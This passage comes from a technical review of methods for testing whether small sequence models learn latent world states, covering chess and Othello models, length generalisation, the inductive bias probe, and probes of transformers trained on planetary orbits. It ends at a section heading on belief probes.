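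| Mislead the board probe | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Model's lowest-ranked move | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Model's highest-ranked move | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The model trained on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86 per cent of the time. If its errors occurred at random at that rate, it would fail in about 6 per cent of games of average length. The search made it fail in 97 per cent of games. No version of the training produced a model that always followed the rules, although more data consistently helped.

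About half of those failures were false endings. The model wrongly ended the game in 50 per cent of cases and made an illegal move in 44.5 per cent. A false ending does break the rules, since every game in that training set ended properly, but it's a different fault from misplacing a piece. The random player provoked an illegal move in 9 per cent of games, so the search was about five times as effective by that measure.

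### Weak adversaries and strong players

The number of faults a test finds depends heavily on the choice of adversary. A tester who only misled the probe or played the lowest-ranked moves would have found faults in 6 or 7 per cent of games against the Lichess model, and might have judged it nearly sound. The search found faults in 38 per cent of games from familiar openings and 86 per cent after random openings.

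Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the Lichess model does well from familiar openings because it plays strong moves, which lead back to positions like those in its training data. The results with random openings support this explanation, but those openings were also longer, at 60 moves instead of 10. Openings of 60 familiar moves would have been a better control. The search already succeeded in 67 per cent of games with only 20 random moves, so length is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

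Errors can also go undetected when a strong player wins early. Against the random player, the Lichess next-token model failed in 11 per cent of games, while the Lichess model trained on equal probabilities failed in 91 per cent. But the first model's games lasted about 50 moves after the opening and the second's about 132, probably because the first soon checkmated its opponent. Counting only illegal moves and false endings, the two models made about 2.9 and 2.5 errors per 1,000 replies. The ranking of these models therefore depends on whether failures are counted per game or per move, and a tester should report both.

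When white played the model's highest-ranked legal moves, three quarters of the failures were false endings. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games ended before the rules required it, for example because a player resigned, so a perfect predictor of human games would also expect some early endings. These failures are therefore evidence against the model having recovered the rules of chess, but not necessarily against it having recovered the process that produced the games.

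Even the strongest of the five strategies can miss faults because it looks only one move ahead, so a search that finds no fault is weak evidence that the model is sound. Suppose a walker model ranks L first at position 1, but only after 30 S's in a row. If its probability for L rises a little with every S, the search will keep choosing S and find the fault. If the probability jumps only at the thirtieth S, choosing S makes no difference until the last step, and the search will probably choose another move before then and miss the fault.

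### Board probes that don't explain the moves

Balogh and Jelasity also used the games to test whether the models' moves depend on the board that a linear probe decodes from the last layer, and their evidence suggests that they do not. White's attempts to cause probe errors made the probe less accurate but were a poor way to provoke illegal moves. If the model chose its moves from the decoded board, most of its illegal moves should be legal on that board, but only 14 per cent were for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games.

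Training the probe together with this model raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5 per cent to almost exactly 100, but the search still succeeded in 98 per cent of games. The researchers also compared the direction at the last layer that changes the board probe's loss fastest with the direction that changes the next-token loss fastest. Across all 24 models, the average cosine distance between these directions ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, where 1 means a right angle. Small changes that improve the decoded board therefore hardly affect the predicted move.

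These measurements all use the last layer, where the model's representation of the board has the least opportunity to affect the move. The chess models might use a board in earlier layers and merely carry a copy to the end, as the Othello network of Hazineh and colleagues seems to do. The results are good evidence that the last-layer board plays little part in choosing moves, but extending that conclusion to the whole network would require edits to the middle layers.

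### Games longer than any in training

None of the training games had more than 150 moves. Many of the chess models, especially those trained on large datasets with equal probabilities, became extremely unreliable as soon as a game passed that length. This probably accounts for most of their failures against weak adversaries. For example, the equal-probability model trained on 10 million random games failed in 87 per cent of games against the random player. Illegal moves and false endings before any such breakdown seem to explain only a small part of that, since Balogh and Jelasity attribute just 12 percentage points to them.

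They take the sudden collapse as a sign that the models do not represent the board independently of length. But the result could be a false negative, because their networks follow the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for every position. Vectors for positions beyond the longest training game are never trained, so a network that represented the board and rules perfectly could still fail there. When the researchers trained 24 networks of the LLaMA design, which encodes position by a fixed rotation, some could make legal moves past move 150. But these networks made more errors earlier in the game and still showed a bias towards the 150-move limit. The architecture seems to explain only part of the collapse.

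### Shortcuts that work at the trained length

Length tests became popular because a network can solve a task at one length by a method that fails at another. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with transformers of 1 to 16 layers, trained to output an automaton's state after every token of a 100-token sequence. For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences.

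A transformer with so few layers can't update the state 100 times in a row, so it must use what Liu and colleagues call a shortcut, a computation with far fewer successive steps than tokens. They prove that every finite automaton has an exact shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. On a line with walls, where a step into a wall has no effect, trained networks had attention heads that found the most recent visit to a wall. Counting steps from that visit is enough to work out the position.

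A transformer can compute the parity of a sequence by counting the 1s with attention and then looking up whether the total is odd, but this shortcut may work only for totals that occurred in training. When Liu and colleagues made 1s more or less common at test time, accuracy fell, and it was worst for the unusual totals. Testing on more sequences of fair coin flips would hardly reveal this failure, because a sequence of 100 flips has more than 70 ones only about once in 60,000 times. Sequences of 100 tokens with 90 ones would reveal it and would also separate the effect of the total from the effect of length.

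Accuracy also fell on longer sequences. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that training covered every position used in the test, reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Untrained positions therefore can't be the whole explanation. Recurrent networks kept perfect accuracy, as did transformers that wrote out the state after each token and attended mainly to recent tokens.

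A test that stops at the longest training length can't show whether a model has learned a general solution or one that works only up to that length. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), four small transformers were all perfect up to length 12, the longest in training. By length 50, three were close to chance, while the largest, with 166,000 parameters, was still perfect at length 1,000. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) links this difference to whether a model shares what it learns across lengths. In its state-tracking tasks, models that shared much of what they learned also worked on longer sequences, while those that shared little or nothing failed beyond the training lengths.

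### When a length failure is to be expected

For some architectures, two models that agree on every string up to some length *C* must agree on all strings. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) shows this for transformers that have no position encodings and round every intermediate result to a fixed finite set of numbers. Such a transformer behaves like an automaton that can never return to a state it has left, so two of them run side by side can pass through only a limited number of states.

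One of their two formulas for *C* is

$$C_1 = \binom{r L + |\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|},$$

where *L* is the number of layers in the larger network, $|\Sigma|$ the number of tokens and *r* a constant that depends on the set of numbers. With three tokens and *rL* = 100, that gives 176,851, far too long to test every string. For transformers with higher precision, Henry and colleagues note that such bounds are uncomputable in the worst case.

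By the same argument, a transformer that can't return to an earlier state must fail on long enough walks, even if it has learned the best rule it can represent. On the walk R L R L R L…, the position alternates between 2 and 1, but the network must eventually settle into a single state and treat both positions alike. As a rough estimate, if attention averages over the tokens so far, neighbouring positions after *t* tokens differ by only 1/*t* in that average. A network that keeps three decimal places therefore can't reliably tell them apart much beyond 1,000 tokens.

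*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) uses a different idealisation, in which transformers can count without limit. It gives an algorithm that decides whether transformers should be able to generalise to longer strings in a given finite automaton's language, by checking whether the language can be expressed in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. The walker's language can be, because a program only has to count R's and L's and check that the difference never leaves the range 0 to 4.

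Small changes to a process can change the answer. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. One of their test languages consists of the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* in any order, and another of *ab* and *aabb*. The transformers performed very differently on the two. If the algorithm predicts failure, a failed length test mostly confirms a limit of the architecture and shows little about what the model did at shorter lengths. If it predicts success, as it does for the walker, a failure just beyond the training length is better evidence that the model learned a faulty rule.

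### Slips by a model with mostly the right rule

Adversarial search treats one illegal move as proof that a model is unsound, which is correct but harsh. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a model that makes occasional errors yet seems to have learned the rules fairly well. The 270-million-parameter transformer predicts Stockfish's preferred move. Its input is the whole board instead of the moves so far, so the test covers only the rules for moving, not whether the model can track a latent state.

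They removed from the training data every board with more pieces of a kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and every board with two bishops of one player on the same colour. They then tested the model on such boards and on other unfamiliar ones:

| Boards | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles and familiar positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% |
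| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions from the variant Chess960 | 96.45% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% |

The model made four illegal moves on the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles and none on 1,000 familiar ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A model that had memorised familiar boards would do much worse on boards with 15 knights. In all four illegal moves, the model moved a pinned piece and exposed its own king to check. Pinned pieces occurred in 342 of the unfamiliar puzzles, so the model can't be ignoring pins altogether.

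Concluding from such a slip that the model lacks the rule would be a false negative. To tell a slip from a wrong rule, a tester can make many variants of the failed position, for instance by moving pieces unrelated to the pin. The model should fail on most of the variants if it has the wrong rule, but on only a few if it merely slipped. Balogh and Jelasity's chess search found errors in nearly every game with some models, which is hard to dismiss as a few slips, although the search also selects for errors. Mészáros and colleagues did no such search, so their model might fail on kinds of boards they did not test.

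### Predictions that training never required

The hardest test checks the model's prediction in a state for which it has never received an answer. For *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens. One token in each group, the parent, is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two, its children, each match the parent with probability *p*. The tokens appear in random order. There were three such processes, with *p* = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each had its own six tokens.

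After seeing one child, the log-odds that the parent has the same sign are

$$\lambda = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Two children that agree double this to 2λ, and two that disagree cancel out. For *p* = 0.8, the probability is 0.80 after one child and 0.94 after two that agree. In one of the three processes, the network read both children during training, but the researchers never trained it to predict the parent after them. A network that stored a separate answer for every pair would have no answer for these pairs, but a network with a shared rule could apply what it had learned from the other two processes.

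The networks mostly did so. Their error on the withheld predictions, measured by KL divergence from the exact answer, was about ten times their overall error but far below that of a random baseline. Their predictions were right after one child, but after two children that agreed, their log-odds fell short of 2λ. The researchers selected each network's checkpoint by comparing its predictions with the exact answers on validation data. If that comparison included the withheld cases, the results somewhat overstate the networks' accuracy.

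Mohammadpour and Franke traced the shortfall to the network's final normalisation. After attention, the activations record only which sign the evidence favours, or that it is balanced, and not how much evidence there is. The normalisation amplifies the signal after two children because it divides by the size of the activations, which is smaller after two children than after one. In the withheld process, the size fell only 67 per cent as much as in the other processes, so the amplification was too weak.

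An intervention supports this account. Moving the activations along the direction that holds the evidence changed the predictions for the parent and the other child together, nearly as Bayes's rule requires. So the networks applied a shared rule with slightly the wrong strength, and they would have failed a test that required exact probabilities. However, a network that always answered 0.5 in the withheld cases would have predicted its training data just as well, so failing the test on those cases would not show that a network had learned the training process badly.

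## Testing how the model extrapolates after fine-tuning

Mohammadpour and Franke deliberately left a gap in their training data and examined what their networks predicted there. A tester can create a similar gap for an existing model by fine-tuning it on a few labelled sequences for a new task, then examining its answers on the others. If the model organises sequences by latent state, a label on one sequence should carry over to every other sequence that leads to the same state.

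Vafa, Chang and colleagues based a test called the inductive bias probe on this idea. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend limited data in some ways and not others. The test uses only the model's answers after fine-tuning and, despite its name, does not read frozen activations.

### How the inductive bias probe works

For a process with finitely many states, the procedure is:

1. Give each state a label, 0 or 1, by flipping a coin.
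2. Draw 100 sequences, label each according to its state, and fine-tune a copy of the model on them.
3. Record that copy's answers on a fixed set of other sequences.
4. Go back to the original model and repeat with new labels and new sequences, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of sequences.

Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the answer of the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. The inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) is the probability that two sequences in the same state get the same answer:

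$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big].$$

The inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB) is the probability that two sequences in different states get different answers:

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big].$$

Accuracy would be the wrong measure, because a dataset may contain no sequence from some states. For those states, any answer is acceptable as long as the model gives the same one for every sequence in a given state. The test depends only on whether two sequences are in the same state, so describing Othello discs as black and white or as mine and yours gives the same result.

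Suppose four fine-tuned copies of a walker model give these answers:

| Copy | R (position 2) | R R L (position 2) | R R (position 3) | R S R (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each copy has two equal-state pairs and four distinct-state pairs. The equal-state pairs agree in 6 of 8 cases, so R-IB is 0.75. The distinct-state pairs agree in 8 of 16 cases, so D-IB is 0.5. A perfect learner would average 1 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB, where the average is 0.5 because two random labels coincide half the time. A learner that always outputs 0 gets 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB. A learner that flips a coin for every sequence averages 0.5 on both, which matches the perfect learner on D-IB.

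Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, presumably by reporting 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB. On that scale, the constant learner gets 1 for R-IB and 0 for D-IB, and the coin flipper gets 0 and 1. The two scores add up to 1 for any learner that ignores the state. Any excess over 1 is twice the difference between the two agreement rates.

### Scores on the walker and in Othello

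The test covered transformers, two recurrent networks (a plain RNN and an LSTM), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which, like the recurrent networks, carry a fixed-size internal state from token to token. After pretraining, all five architectures ranked a legal token first every time on the five-position walker and at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello. The untrained models started from random weights and got the same fine-tuning. Each cell gives the rescaled R-IB, then D-IB.

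| | Walker, untrained | Walker, pretrained | Othello, untrained | Othello, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.44 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.93 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.47 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

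On the walker, the untrained networks' scores added up to little more than 1, so they hardly grouped sequences by position. Pretraining helped every architecture, but it helped the transformer least. If the rescaling is as described, the pretrained transformer gave both sequences the same answer in 74 per cent of equal-state pairs and 66 per cent of distinct-state pairs. The corresponding figures were 89 and 54 for the LSTM, and would be 100 and 50 for a perfect learner. Scores were high on a line of two positions and fell as the line grew to five, and the transformer consistently scored below the others.

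The Othello scores are stranger, because the untrained transformer does better than the pretrained one. At face value, pretraining made the model less likely to group games by board. Something in the test sequences probably makes equal boards easy to recognise without training. Using only openings that are reorderings of one another may not have prevented this, because partial openings with the same moves usually share a board, and an untrained transformer roughly averages the moves it has read.

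A second experiment also gives good reason to doubt that pretraining did harm. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks on three questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more in the top half or the bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. Pretraining raised every architecture's accuracy on every question. The transformer's accuracy on the disc-count question rose from 75 to 96 per cent.

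They conclude that models with better inductive bias scores do better on such tasks. As evidence, they report correlations between accuracy and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for the three questions, but omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. The ratio rises sharply as D-IB approaches 1, a score that a model guessing by coin flip achieves. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio and some of the lowest accuracies, but the correlations stay negative without it. These results don't support using the ratio to predict how well a model will learn new tasks.

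The scores also depend on how many labelled sequences the tester uses for fine-tuning. The pretrained transformer scored 0.86 and 0.36 after fine-tuning on 10 labelled Othello sequences, and 0.58 and 0.85 after fine-tuning on 500. Comparisons are fair only when models are fine-tuned on the same number of sequences, and a tester can make either score alone look good by choosing that number.

### Do the models group states by their legal next tokens?

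Vafa and colleagues tested whether the models use the next-token partition instead of the full state by calculating D-IB separately for pairs of distinct states that allow the same next tokens and pairs that allow different ones. D-IB was lower for the pairs with the same next tokens in all five architectures, both on the walker and in Othello. For the transformer, it was 0.63 against 0.71 on the walker and 0.46 against 0.63 in Othello. So the models confuse states more often when the same moves are legal from both.

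A model that kept only the partition would score 0 on the first measure. The walker models scored between 0.63 and 0.87, so they keep more than the partition. The difference may also have a simpler cause. On the walker, positions 2, 3 and 4 share their legal next tokens and lie 1.3 steps apart on average, while the other pairs average 2.3, so a model that tends to confuse neighbouring positions would show the same pattern. Comparing positions 2 and 3 with positions 1 and 2 would remove this confound, since both pairs are one step apart but only the first pair shares its legal next tokens.

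### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

The best-known application of the test is to planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that predicts orbits has also arrived at Newton's account.

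They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its R² on new systems was above 0.9999. That figure slightly overstates the model's skill because planets move slowly between observations, but its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet stays put.

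The state here consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses, which are continuous. The test therefore replaces exact agreement with the average squared difference between two answers,

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j))^2\big],$$

and compares it with the same quantity for an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true state. The labels in each of the 100 datasets were a random linear function of the state. The fine-tuned transformers often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

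The next experiment used the force itself. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the planets of our own solar system, with the true force for 1 per cent of the observations, it predicted the remaining forces badly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the predictions. They did this on five samples, which they call galaxies:

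| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\big(\sin\big(\tfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\big)+1.45\big)\cdot\tfrac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\big(\sin\big(\tfrac{0.48}{m_1}\big)\big)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\big(r+8569.2+\tfrac{1}{m_1}\big)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

An oracle that averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled states led the same search to Newton's law all five times.

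Vafa and colleagues infer that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the result is weak evidence for this. The five samples are random draws from one test set, and the same fine-tuned model made all the predictions. Finding five unrelated formulas suggests that no short formula fits those predictions, so the search picks up noise. Three of the formulas don't contain the distance at all, and the second is practically constant if $m_1$ is in solar masses, because no simulated planet exceeds a thousandth of a solar mass. The result is still good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

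The choice of target may also have produced a false negative. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so two systems that differ only in that mass give nearly identical sequences, even though the forces can differ by a factor of 10,000. By the Myhill–Nerode rule, the planet's mass isn't part of the state needed for prediction. The oracle was given the mass, but the transformer couldn't infer it from the orbit. The two labeled observations on each test orbit reveal the missing factor, but to use it the model must remember a separate number for each of 1,000 orbits.

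A variant of the experiment largely addresses this objection. It used pairs of bodies with comparable masses, so both masses can be inferred from their motion around their common centre. The search then returned $m_1 e^{-r}$, which is still wrong, although it falls with distance and grows with one of the masses.

### Reading the force without fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the pretrained transformer does encode the force, but that fine-tuning, the method used to test for it, destroys the encoding. To test this, they repeated the orbital experiment, froze the network and fitted a linear probe for the force to the activations at its tenth block. The table gives results on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

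| Method | Correlation with true force | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

The linear probe's 0.91 is evidence against the idea that the network contains nothing like the force. To test the claim that fine-tuning erased it, Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The weights in the deeper blocks had changed by about 10 per cent, and the activations there were very different. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with the planet's speed or distance had fallen by about 0.15. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

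A fall of 0.15 is some way short of erasure. The table also shows the correlation dropping to 0.65 when only the last layer was fine-tuned, which leaves the tenth block unchanged and so can't erase anything there. Some of the loss must therefore have another cause, possibly the training data, because the probe seems to have learned from 10,000 varied orbits and the fine-tuned network from a much narrower set. Narrow data can't explain the strange force laws, though, because Vafa and colleagues used thousands of systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses in the force-law experiment.

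To settle this part of the dispute, a tester could give both methods the same labelled observations, then fit a new linear probe to the fine-tuned network. If the new probe can still recover the force, fine-tuning has only moved the information. If it can't, and fine-tuning on broad data causes the same failure, the evidence that fine-tuning erased the information is much stronger. Fine-tuning an untrained copy of the network would also help show how much pretraining contributed.

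### A failed model that looks competent

Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have already learned something it had not. Internò and colleagues applied their method to networks that predict the next frame of simulated gas flows, with the gas's total internal energy as the target. On a simulated supernova, the networks predicted the flow badly, and a linear probe on their frozen activations accordingly failed, with a correlation of 0.21 and an average error of 140 per cent. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71 and the error 18 per cent.

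Judging the pretrained model by its accuracy after fine-tuning would have produced a false positive, because the network learned the physics from the fine-tuning labels rather than during pretraining. Internal energy depends on quantities such as density and temperature, which the network receives as inputs, so it could learn the relation from scratch.

The case is stronger evidence against using fine-tuned accuracy as a measure than against the inductive bias probe. The probe uses only 100 labels at a time, scores consistency across random tasks and compares each model with an untrained one. If an untrained network had also reached an error of 18 per cent on the supernova, the false positive would have been obvious.

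### What a readable force can and cannot show

Force is a function of position and mass, so any network that represents those well may make the force readable, whatever method it uses to predict. Reading the force from the frozen network therefore doesn't show that the network has learned Newton's mechanics.

The raw-coordinate baseline of 0.45 addresses only part of this objection. It shows that the force isn't a linear function of the input, so the model computed something nonlinear by the tenth block. But a linear probe on coordinates can't compute $1/r^2$, so it was bound to do badly. A small nonlinear network given the coordinates and masses could compute the force almost perfectly without being trained to predict orbits.

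The gas experiments show how weak such a baseline can be. In one of them, the target is 1.5 times the total pressure one step ahead, and the pressure is among the inputs, so a linear function can predict the target almost exactly. The baseline still reached a correlation of only 0.32, probably because it had a separate weight for every pixel and few simulations to learn from. The probe on the frozen network, which applied the same weights everywhere, reached 0.83.

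The usual control, an untrained copy of the model, would be too easy for the orbital transformer to beat. Each coordinate bin starts with its own random vector, so an untrained copy doesn't give neighbouring positions similar vectors. A fairer control would keep the learned embeddings and randomise the layers above them.

A network trained on the wrong process is an even better control. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, trained one network on simulated fluid flow and another on invented dynamics that obey no fluid physics. Three properties of the flow, including its number of vortices, could be decoded with linear probes significantly better from the second network. The equivalent control for planets would be a transformer trained on orbits under some other force, such as one that grows with distance. If Newton's force could be decoded just as well from that transformer, then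 decoding it from a network would not be evidence that the network had learned Newton's law.

Kepler's own account adds a further difficulty. His second law states that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which means that $r^2\omega$ is a constant $h$ for each orbit, where $\omega$ is the planet's angular speed. Substituting this into Newton's formula gives

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{h}\,\omega .$$

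Along any one orbit, the strength of the force is proportional to the angular speed. A network that uses Kepler's laws and never computes a force still needs the angular speed to predict the planet's next position on the ellipse, so a probe could recover the force from the network's representation of angular speed.

### Kepler and Newton as rival processes

Newton's and Kepler's accounts imply the same orbits for a single planet around a star, so comparing outputs on such orbits cannot distinguish them. But a predictor using Newton's method needs only the recent motion and the force, while one using Kepler's fits an ellipse to the positions so far and continues along it.

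In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to determine which method a transformer uses. They first examined the orbital model that Vafa and colleagues had released, and found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates from its token embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. They think a model can't learn the force when its embeddings encode the coordinates this imprecisely. That is probably too strong, since the model's very accurate predictions show that its later layers can distinguish the coordinate bins well enough.

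To avoid the problem, Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and varied the context length, which is the number of past positions available to the network. They then fitted linear probes for the Newtonian quantities, which are the force and its two components, and for the Keplerian ones, which are the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. The table shows approximate R² values at the best layer.

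| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these extremes, each increase in context made the ellipse easier to read and the force harder to read. Longer contexts also gave smaller prediction errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that a long context leads to Kepler's method and a context of two leads to Newton's method.

The reversal is better evidence than a single high score, because general properties of the data or the probe can't easily explain why the order changes. But both sets of quantities are readable from both networks, and the conclusion depends on the difference between 0.9 and 0.999. All the simulated stars had the same mass, so the force depends only on the latest position, which every network receives directly. The researchers made no interventions, so they didn't show that either network uses the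 quantities decoded by the probes.

The case for Kepler's method in the long-context network seems plausible, since averaging over many positions reduces error and there is little other reason to represent the ellipse so precisely. The short-context network clearly can't fit a curve to a long history. It doesn't follow that it computes a force and takes one step with it. In the simplest version of that method, the next position is

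$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration and $\Delta t = 0.2$ the time between observations. On the tightest simulated orbits, the acceleration at the closest point is 100, so the last term would move the planet four units on an orbit one unit long. A network that predicts those orbits well must be doing something more elaborate.

### What would decide the dispute

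Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 transformers to predict the motion of an oscillating spring. Probes found the intermediate quantities of all three numerical methods they considered, with best R² values of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.84. To separate the methods, they replaced activations with ones reconstructed from each method's quantities alone. The third method, which uses a matrix exponential to make one exact step, gave errors about ten times smaller than the other two.

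Kantamneni and colleagues also explained why the other two methods had looked plausible. When they built artificial activations from only the third method's quantities, a probe could read the other two methods' quantities about as well as in the real networks. The same check would be easy for planets. One could build activations from the ellipse and the planet's place on it, then measure how well a linear probe reads the force. If R² is near 0.9, the readable force in the long-context network could be a by-product of Kepler's method. The evidence for all three methods became much weaker when Kantamneni and colleagues added friction to the spring, which is a reason for caution.

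The most direct test would edit the network's encodings of the force and the ellipse separately. For a planet at distance 1, in the units of Liu and colleagues, the tester would raise the encoded force by 10 per cent without changing the encoded position or velocity. If the network takes a simple Newtonian step, its next predicted position should move 0.004 units towards the sun. If it continues an ellipse, that prediction should hardly change, but editing the encoded half-axes should shift its predictions to a different curve. Random edits of the same size would again serve as a control.

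Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, ran a similar test for energy, which stays constant along an orbit. In a network that predicts motion under gravity, a linear probe recovered the energy with an R² of 0.80. They then replaced the activation along the probe's direction with its value from another state and correlated the resulting change in the prediction with the difference in energy between the two states. The correlation was −0.02 for the motion prediction but 0.39 for an extra head trained to output an energy-related quantity, so the edit carried some usable information.

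A correlation near zero doesn't prove that the network ignores the energy when predicting the next state, although it has been taken as proof, because opposite effects can cancel. More energy makes a planet move faster in whatever direction it is already going, which raises a coordinate in some states and lowers it in others. For the force, the tester should therefore calculate the expected shift for each state and compare its size and direction with the observed shift.

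A failed edit alone wouldn't be conclusive, because the probe's direction may be wrong. In an exploratory experiment, Modgil pushed the activations along a direction that predicted a property of the flow almost perfectly, and it had no effect. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) points out the opposite risk, that a model can use a quantity no linear probe extracts.

A test that needs no access to the activations could give independent evidence. The long-context transformer would be given 50 positions on one ellipse, followed by a few positions on the new orbit that the planet takes after a sudden push. A predictor that uses only the recent motion would be right again after two new positions. One that fits an ellipse to everything it has read would stay wrong for longer, because its data would come from two curves. The generating process never produces such a push, so a wrong prediction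 would show which method the model uses but wouldn't count as an error in modeling the process. The test needs a network trained without the noise that Liu and colleagues add to past positions to make long predictions more stable, because with noisy positions even a Newtonian predictor can improve its predictions by averaging over a long history.

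## Several tests on one small model

X built the Markovian Circuit Tracing benchmark, the source of the untrained-network figures given earlier. It applies a loss check, probes, a reconstruction of the transition rule and two kinds of intervention to the same small transformers. The generating process is simple enough that a reader can score some of the rival explanations by hand.

### The process and the networks

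The process has four latent states and six tokens, numbered 1 to 6. All runs of the main experiment use the same transition matrix $T$. Its largest entry is 0.70, so even someone who knew the current state could never be more than 70 per cent sure of the next one. No state leads to state 4 with a probability above 0.25. Only the output rule varies between the three settings. The table gives the probability of each state's most common token.

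| State | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

An observer who starts with no information and sees one token can name the state that emitted it 76 per cent of the time in the easy setting, 57 per cent in the medium one and 32 per cent in the hard one, compared with 25 per cent by guessing.

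X trained 15 two-layer transformers, using five random seeds in each of three settings. Each model was trained on 1,200 sequences for 30 passes in batches of 256, or about 150 updates.

### The loss check

All 15 networks came within 0.02 nats per token of the ideal predictor, but some much simpler models do too. In the hard setting, a model that ignores its input and gives every token a probability of 1/6 is within 0.009 nats of the ideal. The trained networks were 0.019 nats from the ideal on average in that setting, so on average they predicted worse than the uniform model.

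In the easy setting, a table of how often each token follows each other token comes within about 0.019 nats. This table would therefore pass too, though it ignores every token before the latest one.

So the check shows no learning in the hard setting and doesn't rule out a very simple rule in the easy one. It would have been more useful to report how much of the gap between the simplest rival and the ideal predictor each network closed.

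### Belief probes

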